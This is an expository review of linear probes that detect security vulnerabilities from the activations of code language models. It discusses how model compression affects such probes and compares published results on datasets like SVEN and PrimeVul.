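# Linear probes for vulnerability detection in compressed code language models

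## What does it mean to read a vulnerability from a compressed code model?

A code language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of source code, usually to predict the next piece of text. While it processes a function, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers to predict some property of the function, such as whether it contains a security flaw. Code models are large, so engineers often compress them to run on ordinary hardware, by storing the weights in fewer bits or removing parts of the network. A probe adds almost no computation when a model is already processing the code, so it is useful to know whether a probe can identify vulnerable functions and whether compression makes it less accurate.

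The functions below turn the text of a post into part of a web page. They simplify an example that He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, took from a GitHub commit.

```python
# before the fix
def html_content(post):
    text = post.body
    return markdown(text) if text else ""

# after the fix
def html_content(post):
    text = escape(post.body)
    return markdown(text) if text else ""
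```

Suppose any visitor can write a post. Before the fix, a script hidden in a post runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. This flaw is called cross-site scripting. The fix adds one call to `escape`, which replaces characters such as `<` with harmless codes.

A detector receives only one of these functions and has to classify it as vulnerable or safe. The two are nearly identical, and neither shows who writes `post.body`. If only the site's owner can, the first version may be harmless. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, cite a manual inspection in which many functions turned out to be vulnerable only because of the code that calls them. No detector that sees a single function has enough information to classify them.

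### From code to a score

The model first splits the function into tokens, short strings such as `return` or `text`, and replaces each token with a vector. A series of layers then updates these vectors. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. In the generative models that He and Vechev describe, attention draws only on earlier tokens. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector of one token after one layer. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it typically holds around 4,000 numbers. A 200-token function passing through 28 layers produces 5,600 such vectors.

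In a left-to-right model, the two versions of `html_content` have identical activations until `escape` appears. The difference starts there and spreads to later tokens.

A probe needs one vector per function, so the researcher pools the activations of a layer. Mean pooling averages them over all tokens, and maximum pooling keeps the largest value at each position in the vector. Last-token pooling keeps only the final activation, which in a left-to-right model is the only one that can depend on the whole function. The average dilutes a local flaw among hundreds of unrelated tokens, whereas the last activation has mainly to serve the prediction of the next token. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, who probed eight models on C code, attribute to the choice of pooling a difference of 0.117 in AUROC, a measure explained below on which guessing gets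 0.5 and perfection 1. (An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh most, but it is no longer linear.)

With h for the pooled vector, the probe computes

s = w·h + b

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight from w, adds up the products and adds a constant b to get a score s. Logistic regression converts s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−s), and picks the w and b that minimise the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training functions, where y is 1 for a vulnerable function and 0 for a safe one. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights. The model's own weights stay frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they take a reading at each layer without changing the network. They also point out that the training problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in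 a poor local solution.

Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations and s measures how far along it a function lies. For a fix pair, meaning a vulnerable function and the same function after the commit that fixed it, the constant cancels:

s(vulnerable) − s(fixed) = w·(h(vulnerable) − h(fixed))

The probe needs only a direction along which fixes tend to move the activation to rank a vulnerable function and its fixed version correctly. Judging one function alone is much harder because the probe also needs a single threshold that works for every function, whatever else the function does. This difficulty accounts for most of the disagreement between published results.

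### What a good score is evidence of

A model's layers change how easily a simple classifier can extract information about a function, but they cannot add information that was not in the source text. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw bytes, which contain the whole image but which a person could not read quickly enough to escape the lion. In ResNet-50, an image network, the error of their probes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest block they measured.

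The main reason to prefer a linear probe is that a large classifier might work out the answer by itself from activations that do little more than preserve the text. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises this worry, that the probe "learns the task". Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured the problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word type had a random tag. Nothing about language predicts a random tag, so a probe can only memorise it. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

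A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but had a far greater capacity to memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check to run.

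Linear probes can still memorise, though, and scoring 71.2% on random tags takes a good deal of memorising. With 4,000 numbers per activation, a linear probe can in general fit any labelling of about 4,000 functions, so only its results on functions held out of training are informative. Melo and colleagues reduce each activation to 50 numbers before fitting their classification probes. It is also unclear how to apply the control task to code, because a vulnerability label belongs to a whole function. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that the task suits properties of single words and that its extension to whole sentences is uncertain. Cichoń and Dmitruk shuffled the labels instead, and their probe then ranked 42 to 50% of fix pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

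Belinkov reports an opposing argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. This seems right as a claim about information, but the source text always holds at least as much information as any layer computed from it, so the estimate would reveal little about what the model has done with the text. Someone who only wants to catch flaws has no reason to refuse a larger probe that works better, but linearity matters for claims about the model and for limiting computation.

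Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. The probe is trained separately from the model, and Belinkov stresses that it can establish only a correlation between activations and a property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models. A direct test of whether a model uses the probe's direction w is to shift the activations along w and see whether the output changes. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that probes ranked a median of 78% of fix pairs correctly when the two versions had nearly the same length, while the written verdicts of six of the models ranked only 50 to 57% of pairs correctly. They did not shift the activations, so nobody knows whether those models use the direction.

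A probe may be able to detect vulnerabilities using information that the model's outputs don't depend on, without explaining them. But that lack of dependence could matter for compression. Engineers usually check a compressed model by its outputs, so compression could remove this information without failing the check. No experiment described here tests this inference.

### What compression does to the activations

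Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Models commonly come with 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit integer can take only the sixteen values from −8 to 7, as Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025), in *LPASS*, note in their summary of the technique, so a group of weights shares a scale that maps the integers back to roughly the original size. Take four weights, the largest of them 0.70, and set the scale to 0.70/7 = 0.10. Divide each weight by the scale, round, and multiply back:

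| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

No rounding error can exceed half the scale, which is 0.05 here. With 8-bit integers, the scale would shrink to about 0.0055 and no error would exceed 0.003. A single large weight makes the rounding much coarser for the whole group. Adding a weight of 2.8 to this group would raise the scale to 0.40, so both 0.14 and −0.04 would round to zero. Real schemes therefore keep the groups small.

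These errors affect a probe by changing the activations. If the four weights multiply the inputs 1, 2, −1 and 3, the original sum is −0.20 and the quantised sum is 0.00. If the inputs are 1, 2, 1 and 0, the errors cancel and both sums are 0.20. Millions of such small shifts change the activation from h to h + Δh, which changes the score of a probe trained on the original model by w·Δh. A small error along w can therefore reverse the order of a close fix pair, while even a large error at right angles to w does not change the score. Quantisation reduces the memory needed for 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes at 16 bits to 3.5 at 4 bits, plus a little for the scales.

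Pruning removes weights or whole components from a model. In layer pruning, an engineer deletes every layer above a chosen cut-off. The remaining layers don't depend on the deleted ones, so their activations stay exactly the same, and so does the score from a probe on any of them. For example, a probe on layer 12 of a 24-layer model gives the same score with or without the top 12 layers. This holds only until someone fine-tunes the shortened model, which means training its weights further on a particular task.

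Knowledge distillation trains a new, smaller model, the student, to reproduce the responses of a larger one, the teacher. The student develops its own activations, often of a different length, so a probe fitted to the teacher does not work on the student and the researcher has to train another. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues knew of only two earlier efforts to compress vulnerability detectors, and both distilled CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two early code models. The students were fast, but they distinguished vulnerable from safe code with 59.9% accuracy, about ten points better than guessing. It is unclear how much accuracy was lost in distillation, because the teachers may have done little better.

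### Measuring a detector

Published results use several metrics, and the same scores can look strong on one metric and useless on another. The ten scores below are invented and cover five fix pairs. The probe flags a function when its score is at least 0.50.

| Fix pair | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.41 | 0.33 |
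| E | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The paired win-rate is the share of pairs in which the vulnerable version scores higher. The probe scores the vulnerable version higher in four out of five pairs, or 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) uses this metric on real vulnerabilities and drops exact ties.

AUROC is the probability that a random vulnerable function scores above a random safe one, whether or not they belong to the same pair. Five vulnerable and five fixed versions give 25 comparisons. The vulnerable version scores higher in 14 of them, so AUROC is 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe scores each vulnerable function close to its own fix and usually higher, but scores vary widely from pair to pair.

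The remaining metrics depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, the probe flags six functions, three of them vulnerable. Precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, is 50%. Recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the probe flags, is 60%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.55. The false positive rate, the share of safe functions that the probe flags, is 60%.

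Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. A detector gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. This probe scores zero on that test because it flags both versions of A, B and C and clears both versions of D and E.

Lowering the threshold to 0.20 makes the probe flag everything. The paired win-rate and AUROC do not change, but F1 rises to 0.67. Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same effect in real models. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions of a pair, but only 0.16 with how often it got a pair right.

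Ranking the two versions of a function is also easier than classifying a function on its own. Melo and colleagues took the direction from the average safe activation to the average vulnerable one and found that in 87 to 88% of fix pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along it than the fixed version. Their logistic-regression probe, which judged functions one at a time, peaked at an AUROC of 0.648. Both results describe the same models, so quoting only the first would make the method sound close to ready for use.

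### The data

Researchers sort flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue with more than 400 categories of software weakness. For example, cross-site scripting is CWE-79, and writing past the end of a buffer, a classic error in C, is CWE-787. Studies of probes and compressed detectors repeatedly use four datasets.

Big-Vul contains hundreds of thousands of functions from real projects. When a commit fixed a publicly recorded vulnerability, the dataset labels the earlier version of every function changed in that commit as vulnerable. This shortcut also mislabels many harmless functions.

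*DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) applies the same rule to a wider range of C and C++ projects. It contains 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 non-vulnerable functions from 7,514 commits and covers 150 CWEs.

SVEN is a small, hand-checked dataset of 1,606 functions in C, C++ and Python, covering nine CWEs. Half the functions are vulnerable, and each is paired with its fixed version. He and Vechev built the dataset to train a method for steering code generation.

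Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul by merging Big-Vul, DiverseVul and two similar collections, removing duplicates and applying stricter labelling rules. It contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions across 140 CWEs, with 5,480 fix pairs. Its test set comes from the most recent commits.

Accuracy, precision and F1 depend on the share of vulnerable functions in a dataset, while recall and false positive rate do not. PrimeVul's test portion has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 benign ones, so a detector that labels every function benign is 97.3% accurate. A more useful detector, with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, has 89% precision and an F1 of 0.84 on a balanced set. On PrimeVul's test portion, the same detector would raise about 2,520 false alarms alongside 556 correct flags, which lowers its precision to 18% and its F1 to 0.29. Ding and colleagues therefore also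 report the share of vulnerable functions that a detector misses with its false positive rate capped at 0.5%, which here allows about 126 false alarms.

### Detecting, compressing and forecasting

A vulnerability probe learns from functions labelled vulnerable or safe, and the score it gives a new function is the end result. The metrics above apply directly to that score.

Researchers also use probes to guide compression. They train one at each layer, compare the accuracies, and cut the model at the layer where accuracy peaks. They don't use the scores of individual functions after that. The labels don't have to be about security. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues train their probes to predict simple features related to code complexity. The two versions of `html_content` have the same number of lines and the same single branch, so a probe that perfectly predicted line count or branch count would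 give the same answer for both versions.

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues use the accuracy of those same probes for a different purpose, to forecast how precise a compressed detector will be after fine-tuning. The forecast is a single number for a whole model on a whole dataset, and it can be accurate even if the probe cannot distinguish any vulnerable function from its fixed version.

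## Do the activations of an uncompressed code model reveal vulnerable code?

Measuring how much compression weakens a vulnerability probe requires a baseline from the uncompressed model. Ivan Wiryadi's workshop paper *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* provides figures for Python code. It compares probes on five open models with the models' own answers when asked about the code. Wiryadi ran every model at 16 bits per weight to keep quantisation from affecting the comparison.

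### One probe per model, tested on new flaw types

Wiryadi trained the probes on SVEN's Python pairs, which cover four types of flaw: path traversal (CWE-22), command injection (CWE-78), SQL injection (CWE-89) and cross-site scripting. In path traversal, a user-supplied file name leads outside the intended folder. In command and SQL injection, user input becomes part of a system command or a database query. All four flaws let untrusted input reach a sensitive operation, and the usual fix is to check or escape the input first.

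Each repository's functions went entirely into either the training set or the test set, and cross-validation kept repositories together too. Otherwise, a probe could score well by recognising a project's coding style or a near-copy of a training function. For each model, Wiryadi tried a range of layers, four kinds of pooling and three strengths of the penalty on large weights, and kept the combination with the best cross-validated AUROC.

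Wiryadi then tested each probe on 152 SVEN functions from unseen repositories. He also tested the same probes, without retraining, on vulnerabilities from PatchEval, a collection of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and their fixes. The PatchEval column below covers 147 Python vulnerabilities that were fixed by changing a single function and are not labeled with any of the four training types.

| Model | Layer | Pooling | AUROC, SVEN | Paired win-rate, PatchEval | 95% interval |
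|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 11 | maximum | 0.846 | 61.2% | 52.8–68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | windowed maximum | 0.821 | 66.2% | 57.8–73.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 7 | maximum | 0.844 | 60.8% | 52.7–68.5% |
| Devstral-Small | 21 | maximum | 0.771 | 66.9% | 58.6–74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | maximum | 0.787 | 63.4% | 55.2–70.9% |

On the SVEN functions, the probes classified 72 to 77% correctly at a threshold of 0.5. With only 152 functions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so these results don't reliably rank the models. AUROC fell from 0.846 in cross-validation to 0.771 on the test functions for Devstral-Small and 0.787 for Llama, and changed by less than 0.02 for the other three models. Some drop is normal, because the cross-validation score of the best of many combinations is usually partly luck.

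Every selected probe used some form of maximum pooling. The windowed version works on runs of 16 neighbouring tokens instead of single tokens. Maximum pooling makes sense if a flaw affects the activations at only a few tokens. The selected layers follow no obvious pattern, and the largest model has the earliest one. Each probe reads the activation as it enters the numbered layer. Wiryadi reports only the selected layers, so we can't tell how quickly accuracy falls on either side of them.

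The PatchEval result is more informative because the probes had no training examples of those flaw types. All five intervals lie above 50%, so the probes learned something that isn't specific to the four training types. The signal is still weak, since the probes ranked the fixed version as more dangerous in at least a third of the pairs. The win-rates exclude exact ties. The published intervals are consistent with 133 to 143 ranked pairs per model, which implies 4 to 14 ties, and counting each tie as half a success would lower the win-rates by at most about 1.5 points.

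Wiryadi also scored vulnerabilities whose fixes changed several functions, by matching each function with its fixed version and averaging the differences. The win-rates were 62 to 69% on all 234 vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data, and 64 to 80% on 169 vulnerabilities of types present in it. The two Qwen models did about ten points better on the familiar types (rising from 66.4 to 75.9% and from 69.4 to 79.8%). The other three models changed by three points or less, and Llama did no better on familiar types than on new ones. In those three models, the probe seems to have picked up something fairly general.

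The experiment does not test a fixed threshold on PatchEval. The AUROC figures come from the four flaw types used in training, and the results on new types all compare a function with its own fix. Wiryadi names an absolute threshold as the main step still needed before deployment.

### Asking the model instead of reading it

An alternative to a probe is to ask the model whether a function is vulnerable. Wiryadi asked each model for a YES or NO in three ways: with no examples, with a few worked examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step (chain of thought). The answers rarely distinguished a vulnerable function from its fixed version. Depending on the model and the prompt, both versions got the same answer in 72 to 97% of pairs. Step-by-step reasoning lowered this only to 72–86%. Across all models and prompts, the answer was YES for the vulnerable version and NO for the fixed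 one in only 1 to 13% of pairs.

Before writing a word, though, a model computes a number called a logit for every token it could write next. The logits for YES and NO can be turned into a probability:

p(YES) = e^(z_YES) / (e^(z_YES) + e^(z_NO))

Suppose the logit for NO is higher by 0.85 on the vulnerable version and by 1.05 on the fixed one. Then p(YES) is 0.30 for the vulnerable version and 0.26 for the fixed one. The model writes NO both times, but the probabilities still rank the pair correctly. On PatchEval, these probabilities tied in at most 1% of pairs, so Wiryadi could compare their win-rates directly with the probe's:

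| Method | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | DeepSeek-Coder | Devstral-Small | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, no examples | 43.8%* | 49.0% | 33.6%* | 48.6%* | 50.3% |
| Logits, few examples | 44.5%* | 56.5% | 35.4%* | 45.6%* | 49.3%* |
| Logits, chain of thought | 57.8% | 55.5% | 44.7%* | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| Probe | 61.2% | 66.2% | 60.8% | 66.9% | 63.4% |

An asterisk marks a prompt that the probe beat by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.05) in a McNemar test, which counts only the pairs where one method is right and the other is wrong. The probe has the higher win-rate in all fifteen comparisons. Its lead is significant on three models without examples and on four with a few examples, but on only one, DeepSeek-Coder, with chain of thought. Wiryadi's evidence that a probe beats prompting without chain of thought is therefore fairly good, but there is only thin evidence that it beats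 chain-of-thought reasoning followed by reading the logits. Chain of thought requires the model to generate text, whereas the probe needs only one pass over the function.

DeepSeek-Coder's figures deserve a closer look. A win-rate of 33.6% is far below chance, which means the model's probability of YES was usually higher for the fixed version. One possible reason is that fixes often add security-related code, such as a call to `escape`, and that this makes the model more likely to answer YES. Whatever the reason, someone with a few dozen labelled pairs could notice the reversal and flip the ranking, which would then be right about 66% of the time. That is better than the probe's 60.8%. (DeepSeek-Coder also gave no verdict 16% of the time without examples, so the two figures come from slightly different sets of pairs.)

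The comparison seems uneven because the probe learns from labelled functions which direction means "vulnerable", while the prompted answer isn't fitted to any labels. A fairer baseline would be a small classifier trained on the logits with the same SVEN pairs. It might still do worse than the probe, since most of the logit win-rates are close to 50% and reversing the predictions would barely improve them. Cichoń and Dmitruk found a much wider gap on C and C++ code, where the yes/no logits of six models ranked 45 to 55% of pairs correctly and probes on the same models ranked 81 to 82% correctly.

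### A separate probe for each flaw type

Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, also used SVEN but set up the problem differently. They kept all nine flaw types, in C and C++ as well as Python, and trained a separate probe for each type on about 50 to 150 functions. Each probe reads the activation of the last token. They tested it on functions of the type it was trained on, half of them vulnerable, so their results measure detection of known flaw types one function at a time. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder:

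| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| Linear probe, code only | 66% | 68% | 75% |
| Linear probe, with examples in the prompt | 69% | 79% | 82% |
| Same, on activations reduced to 50–100 numbers | 72% | 76% | 78% |
| Non-linear probe, with examples in the prompt | 72% | 77% | 80% |

The figures are accuracies, and guessing would give 50%. The labels of two rows may be swapped. In the appendix, Yu and colleagues break the results down by flaw type. The table there with averages of 69, 79 and 82% has a caption that describes reduced activations, while the averages of 72, 76 and 78% appear in the other table. The two sets differ by at most four points, so swapping them would change the results little.

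The non-linear probe has two or three layers and could learn patterns that a weighted sum misses. It scored within three points of the linear probe at every size, and Yu and colleagues conclude that a linear probe is enough for this task. That conclusion may be too strong, because a larger classifier can't learn much from 100 training functions, even if the activations contain a useful but complicated pattern.

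Adding two vulnerable and two safe functions to the prompt as examples improved the linear probe by 3, 11 and 7 points for the three model sizes. The examples came before the function under test, so they could affect its activations. The models' written answers were no better than guessing, even though their prompts also included such examples. Measuring the effect of compression requires the same prompt before and after, because changing the prompt alone can shift accuracy by ten points.

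The written answers did somewhat better than the table suggests. The 40% for the 14B model counts as errors the 27% of responses that contained no usable answer. About 55% of the usable answers were right. The averages also hide large differences between flaw types. Yu and colleagues also prompted a 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder. On SQL injection, it flagged 99% of vulnerable functions and cleared 68% of safe ones, which is as good as many of the probes. On the five types that occur mainly in C code, it flagged at most 2% of vulnerable functions and cleared nearly everything else.

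Small test sets make these results imprecise. The accuracy for each flaw type is a multiple of 10%, which, together with the F1 scores, is consistent with a test set of five vulnerable and five safe functions per type. Nine types would make 90 functions per model, giving each average a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, and the difference between 79% and 82% would be about three functions. Yu and colleagues also describe a random split within each flaw type and mention no separation by repository, so their probes may have been tested on projects they had seen in training, an advantage Wiryadi's probes did not have.

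### Do larger models give better probes?

Yu and colleagues observe that their probes improve with model size, but the breakdown by flaw type suggests that this applies mainly to Python. Average accuracy on the four mostly-Python types rose from 68–75% in the 3B model to 88–93% in the 14B model (the ranges span two appendix tables). On the five mostly-C types, it was 70% in the 3B model and 70–74% in the 14B model. Accuracy stayed at 60% in the largest model for reading past the end of a buffer (CWE-125) and for using a null pointer (CWE-476).

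Other experiments don't support a general trend with size. The largest of Wiryadi's five models had the lowest win-rate on PatchEval, and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B beat the 7B version there but not on SVEN. On C code, Melo and colleagues found that the average share of correctly ordered pairs was 85.9% for three 7B models and 85.6% for their 13B to 15B counterparts. A larger model may well help with some Python flaws, but three sizes of one model family and ten test functions per flaw type are too few to establish it.

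### Why the results on C and C++ disagree

Wiryadi left C and C++ out of the main experiment because preliminary runs scored at chance on the flaw types that occur mostly in those languages. The paper gives no figures for those runs and doesn't establish whether the language, the flaw types or the amount of data caused the poor results.

Given the other studies, the language alone is an unlikely explanation. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes ranked 81 to 82% of C and C++ pairs correctly, and one of those probes used the 8B version of Llama 3.1, which Wiryadi also used. The amount of data is a more plausible cause. By Melo and colleagues' count, SVEN contains 423 C pairs spread over several flaw types, while Cichoń and Dmitruk worked with 1,000 pairs and Melo and colleagues with up to 4,101 from a single dataset. How the data is used also matters, because a probe trained and tested on the same broad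 mix of C flaws has an easier task than one tested on flaw types absent from its training data.

Judging whether a single C function is vulnerable is hard even with plenty of data. Melo and colleagues reached an AUROC of at most 0.648. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) got 58.9 to 60.0% accuracy on PrimeVul with an attention probe, 7.4 to 8.7 points above the same models' direct answers. They call the data behind earlier linear probes, including those of Yu and colleagues, "toy datasets". The label is harsh for SVEN, whose functions come from real commits, but SVEN is small and covers only nine flaw types. An accuracy of 80% on SVEN is therefore little reason to expect the same on a large collection of real C code.

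### Cleaner separation from an easier question

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) report a much clearer result in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*. They subtracted the average activation for insecure code from the average for secure code and used the difference as a security direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, secure and insecure examples separated clearly along one axis at layer 15 of 32, but not at layers 5 or 25. The directions for Python, C++ and Java were also similar, with cosine similarities between 0.84 and 0.95 in three models trained on code (1 is identical and 0 is at right angles).

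The set-up used by Wendlinger and colleagues explains much of the difference between their results and those above. Their code came from a synthetic dataset of vulnerable snippets and corrected versions, not from commits to real projects. More importantly, each prompt contained both versions, labelled (A) and (B), and they recorded the activation at the answer letter. The model could compare the two versions directly, and the activation had to represent only which version the letter stood for. A detector that receives a single function cannot make this comparison. Wendlinger and colleagues also applied their direction to single pieces of code, but the one example they show does not give a detection rate. In that example, the tokens that align least with the direction belong to a function that hashes passwords with MD5, an outdated method.

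Wendlinger and colleagues also tested whether the security direction influences the model's choices. In a multiple-choice test, adding the direction to Llama's activations at layers 13 to 15 made it choose the secure version more often. Subtracting it made Llama choose the insecure version more often, and this effect was larger.

Yu and colleagues tried something similar while their models were writing code. Whenever a probe indicated a flaw, they shifted the activation along that probe's direction, and they checked the finished code with CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known flaws. The share of code that passed rose from 76.8% to 84.3% in the 7B model but fell by half a percentage point or less in the 3B and 14B models. Subtracting the directions in the 7B model, which should have made the code less secure, also raised the share, to 80.4%. Because the intervention and its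 opposite both appeared to help, at least part of the improvement must come from something other than what the directions represent.

### Activations before the code exists

All the probes so far read existing code. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) asked whether the activations at the end of a programming request predict the security of the code that the model has yet to write. They used a benchmark that runs separate tests of each generated program's function and security, which avoids the unreliable labels that come from commits.

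They changed the requests slightly, sometimes by a single letter, and recorded how the outcome changed. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder 33B to omit a check against path traversal. They then trained probes, some of which could be non-linear, on the activation of the request's last token. On held-out variants of the requests, AUROC averaged about 0.70 for each of three models with 30 to 70 billion parameters.

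The average was 0.753 for input-handling flaws, such as SQL injection, and 0.674 for insecure settings, such as a weak encryption method. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model has to plan an input check before it starts writing, because the check changes the structure of the function, but can choose an encryption method when it reaches that word. They propose testing this explanation with probes that read activations while the model writes, but have not done so. All four flaw types in Wiryadi's training data involve input handling, so Wiryadi's probes may have learned from an easier part of the problem.

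The 0.70 is hard to compare with the figures for existing code for two reasons. First, each probe covers one model, one programming language and one flaw type, so it mostly distinguishes altered versions of the same few requests. Second, the probes predict whether code will both work and be secure, so a program that fails to run counts as a negative example. Probes that predicted only whether the code would work performed about equally well, so these probes could partly be detecting that the model is about to make any kind of error, not specifically a security flaw.

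## Does the probe detect the vulnerability or something that accompanies it?

A fix usually changes more about a function than its security. In the opening example, the fix stops the attack by calling `escape`, but this also makes `html_content` longer and gives it another function call. If most fixes in a dataset add code, a probe can rank fix pairs well by learning how added code shifts the activations, even if the model has no representation of the flaw. Two studies of C and C++ functions report enough detail to separate some of these possibilities.

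### One direction for all fixes

Melo and colleagues studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, CodeLlama, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder series. Their main dataset, DeltaSecommits, has 1,618 pairs of C functions from commits that fixed publicly recorded vulnerabilities. They repeated the analysis on SVEN's C pairs and on PreciseBugs, a larger collection of real fixes.

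Melo and colleagues started with an easier task, telling types of flaw apart. For each pair of CWEs, they trained a probe on vulnerable functions only, for example to separate path traversal from buffer overflows. The median AUROC was 0.877, although closely related memory errors scored only 0.58 to 0.72. Probes trained to separate vulnerable functions from safe ones peaked at 0.648. Melo and colleagues conclude that the models represent what code does much better than whether it is safe. However, the 0.877 is weak evidence that the models recognise flaws, because functions that open files and functions that copy memory use different vocabulary. A fix leaves most of that vocabulary in place, so probes could probably separate the fixed versions by type about as well.

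To rank pairs, they used a single direction d at each layer:

d = (v̄ − f̄) / ‖v̄ − f̄‖

Here v̄ is the average activation of the vulnerable functions in the training pairs, and f̄ is the average for their fixed versions. Dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1. A test pair with activations v and f is ordered correctly when (v − f)·d is positive. This held for 87 to 88% of pairs at layers 3 to 23 and for 70% at layer 27, the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B.

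The difference between two averages equals the average of the differences, so d is the average effect of undoing a fix. It includes anything most fixes have in common.

Melo and colleagues also computed separate directions for memory safety, injection, resource leaks and information disclosure. On average, a direction from one family correctly ranked 83.9% of another family's pairs. Transfer was weaker for injection flaws, at 70 to 75%. These results could mean that the models have a general representation of vulnerability, but, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, a general effect of editing code would transfer just as well. Telling the two apart would require comparable pairs from refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, but the C++ refactoring dataset they cite has only 16 examples.

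Vulnerable functions in DeltaSecommits are 20% longer on average, so the researchers checked whether the probes merely measure length. They used regression to remove the part of each activation that length predicts, then retrained the classification probes. Peak AUROC was between 0.641 and 0.657 across the eight models, about the same as before. This is a good control for classification, but they give no length-controlled figure for ranking pairs, where length matters more because the two versions of a function differ in little else.

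The 20% also doesn't show which version is usually longer. If nine of ten fixes lengthen a function from 100 to 105 tokens and the tenth shortens one from 400 to 100, the vulnerable versions are 24% longer on average, but the fixed version is longer in nine of the ten pairs.

The way d changes across layers is another reason to suspect that it tracks length. It is almost identical at every layer from 3 to 23, with an average cosine similarity of 0.993, but has almost no similarity to the direction at the last layer. In many language models, a few entries in the first token's activation are far larger than all others and stay nearly constant from an early layer until close to the end of the network. Averaging over all tokens divides these entries by the number of tokens, so they are smaller in longer functions. Melo and colleagues computed d without rescaling the activations, so such entries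 could dominate it and make it rank pairs mainly by length. This explanation is conjecture, but recomputing d without the first token would test it.

### How 88% and 0.648 can both be true

An invented example shows how a score can rank pairs well and still classify single functions badly. Suppose the scores of vulnerable and fixed functions each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The AUROC depends only on the gap Δ between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

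AUROC = Φ(Δ/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above the mean. Since Φ(0.38) = 0.648, an AUROC of 0.648 requires Δ = 0.54, or 5.4 points. If fixed functions average 50 and vulnerable ones 55.4, the two distributions overlap heavily, and even the best threshold, 52.7, classifies only 61% of functions correctly.

Ranking a pair depends on the difference between its two scores, which varies less if the scores rise and fall together. With a correlation of ρ between them,

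paired win-rate = Φ(Δ/√(2(1 − ρ)))

If the scores were unrelated, ρ would be 0 and the win-rate would be 65%, the same as the AUROC. A win-rate of 88% requires ρ to be about 0.90. The vulnerable version scores 5.4 points higher on average, and at this correlation the difference has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so it is positive in 88% of pairs. A correlation of 0.90 is plausible for two functions that share nearly all their text.

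The same assumptions predict how often a threshold of 52.7 gets both versions right. Lbath and Amini report the corresponding figures for their attention probe, which scored each function in PrimeVul's 435 test pairs separately. The last column shows their results with the model GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Outcome | Invented scores, ρ = 0 | Invented scores, ρ = 0.90 | Lbath and Amini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions classified correctly | 61% | 61% | 60.0% |
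| Pairs with both versions right | 37% | 22% | 22.3% |
| Pairs with the same label twice | 48% | 77% | 75.4% |
| Pairs with the labels reversed | 16% | 1% | 2.3% |

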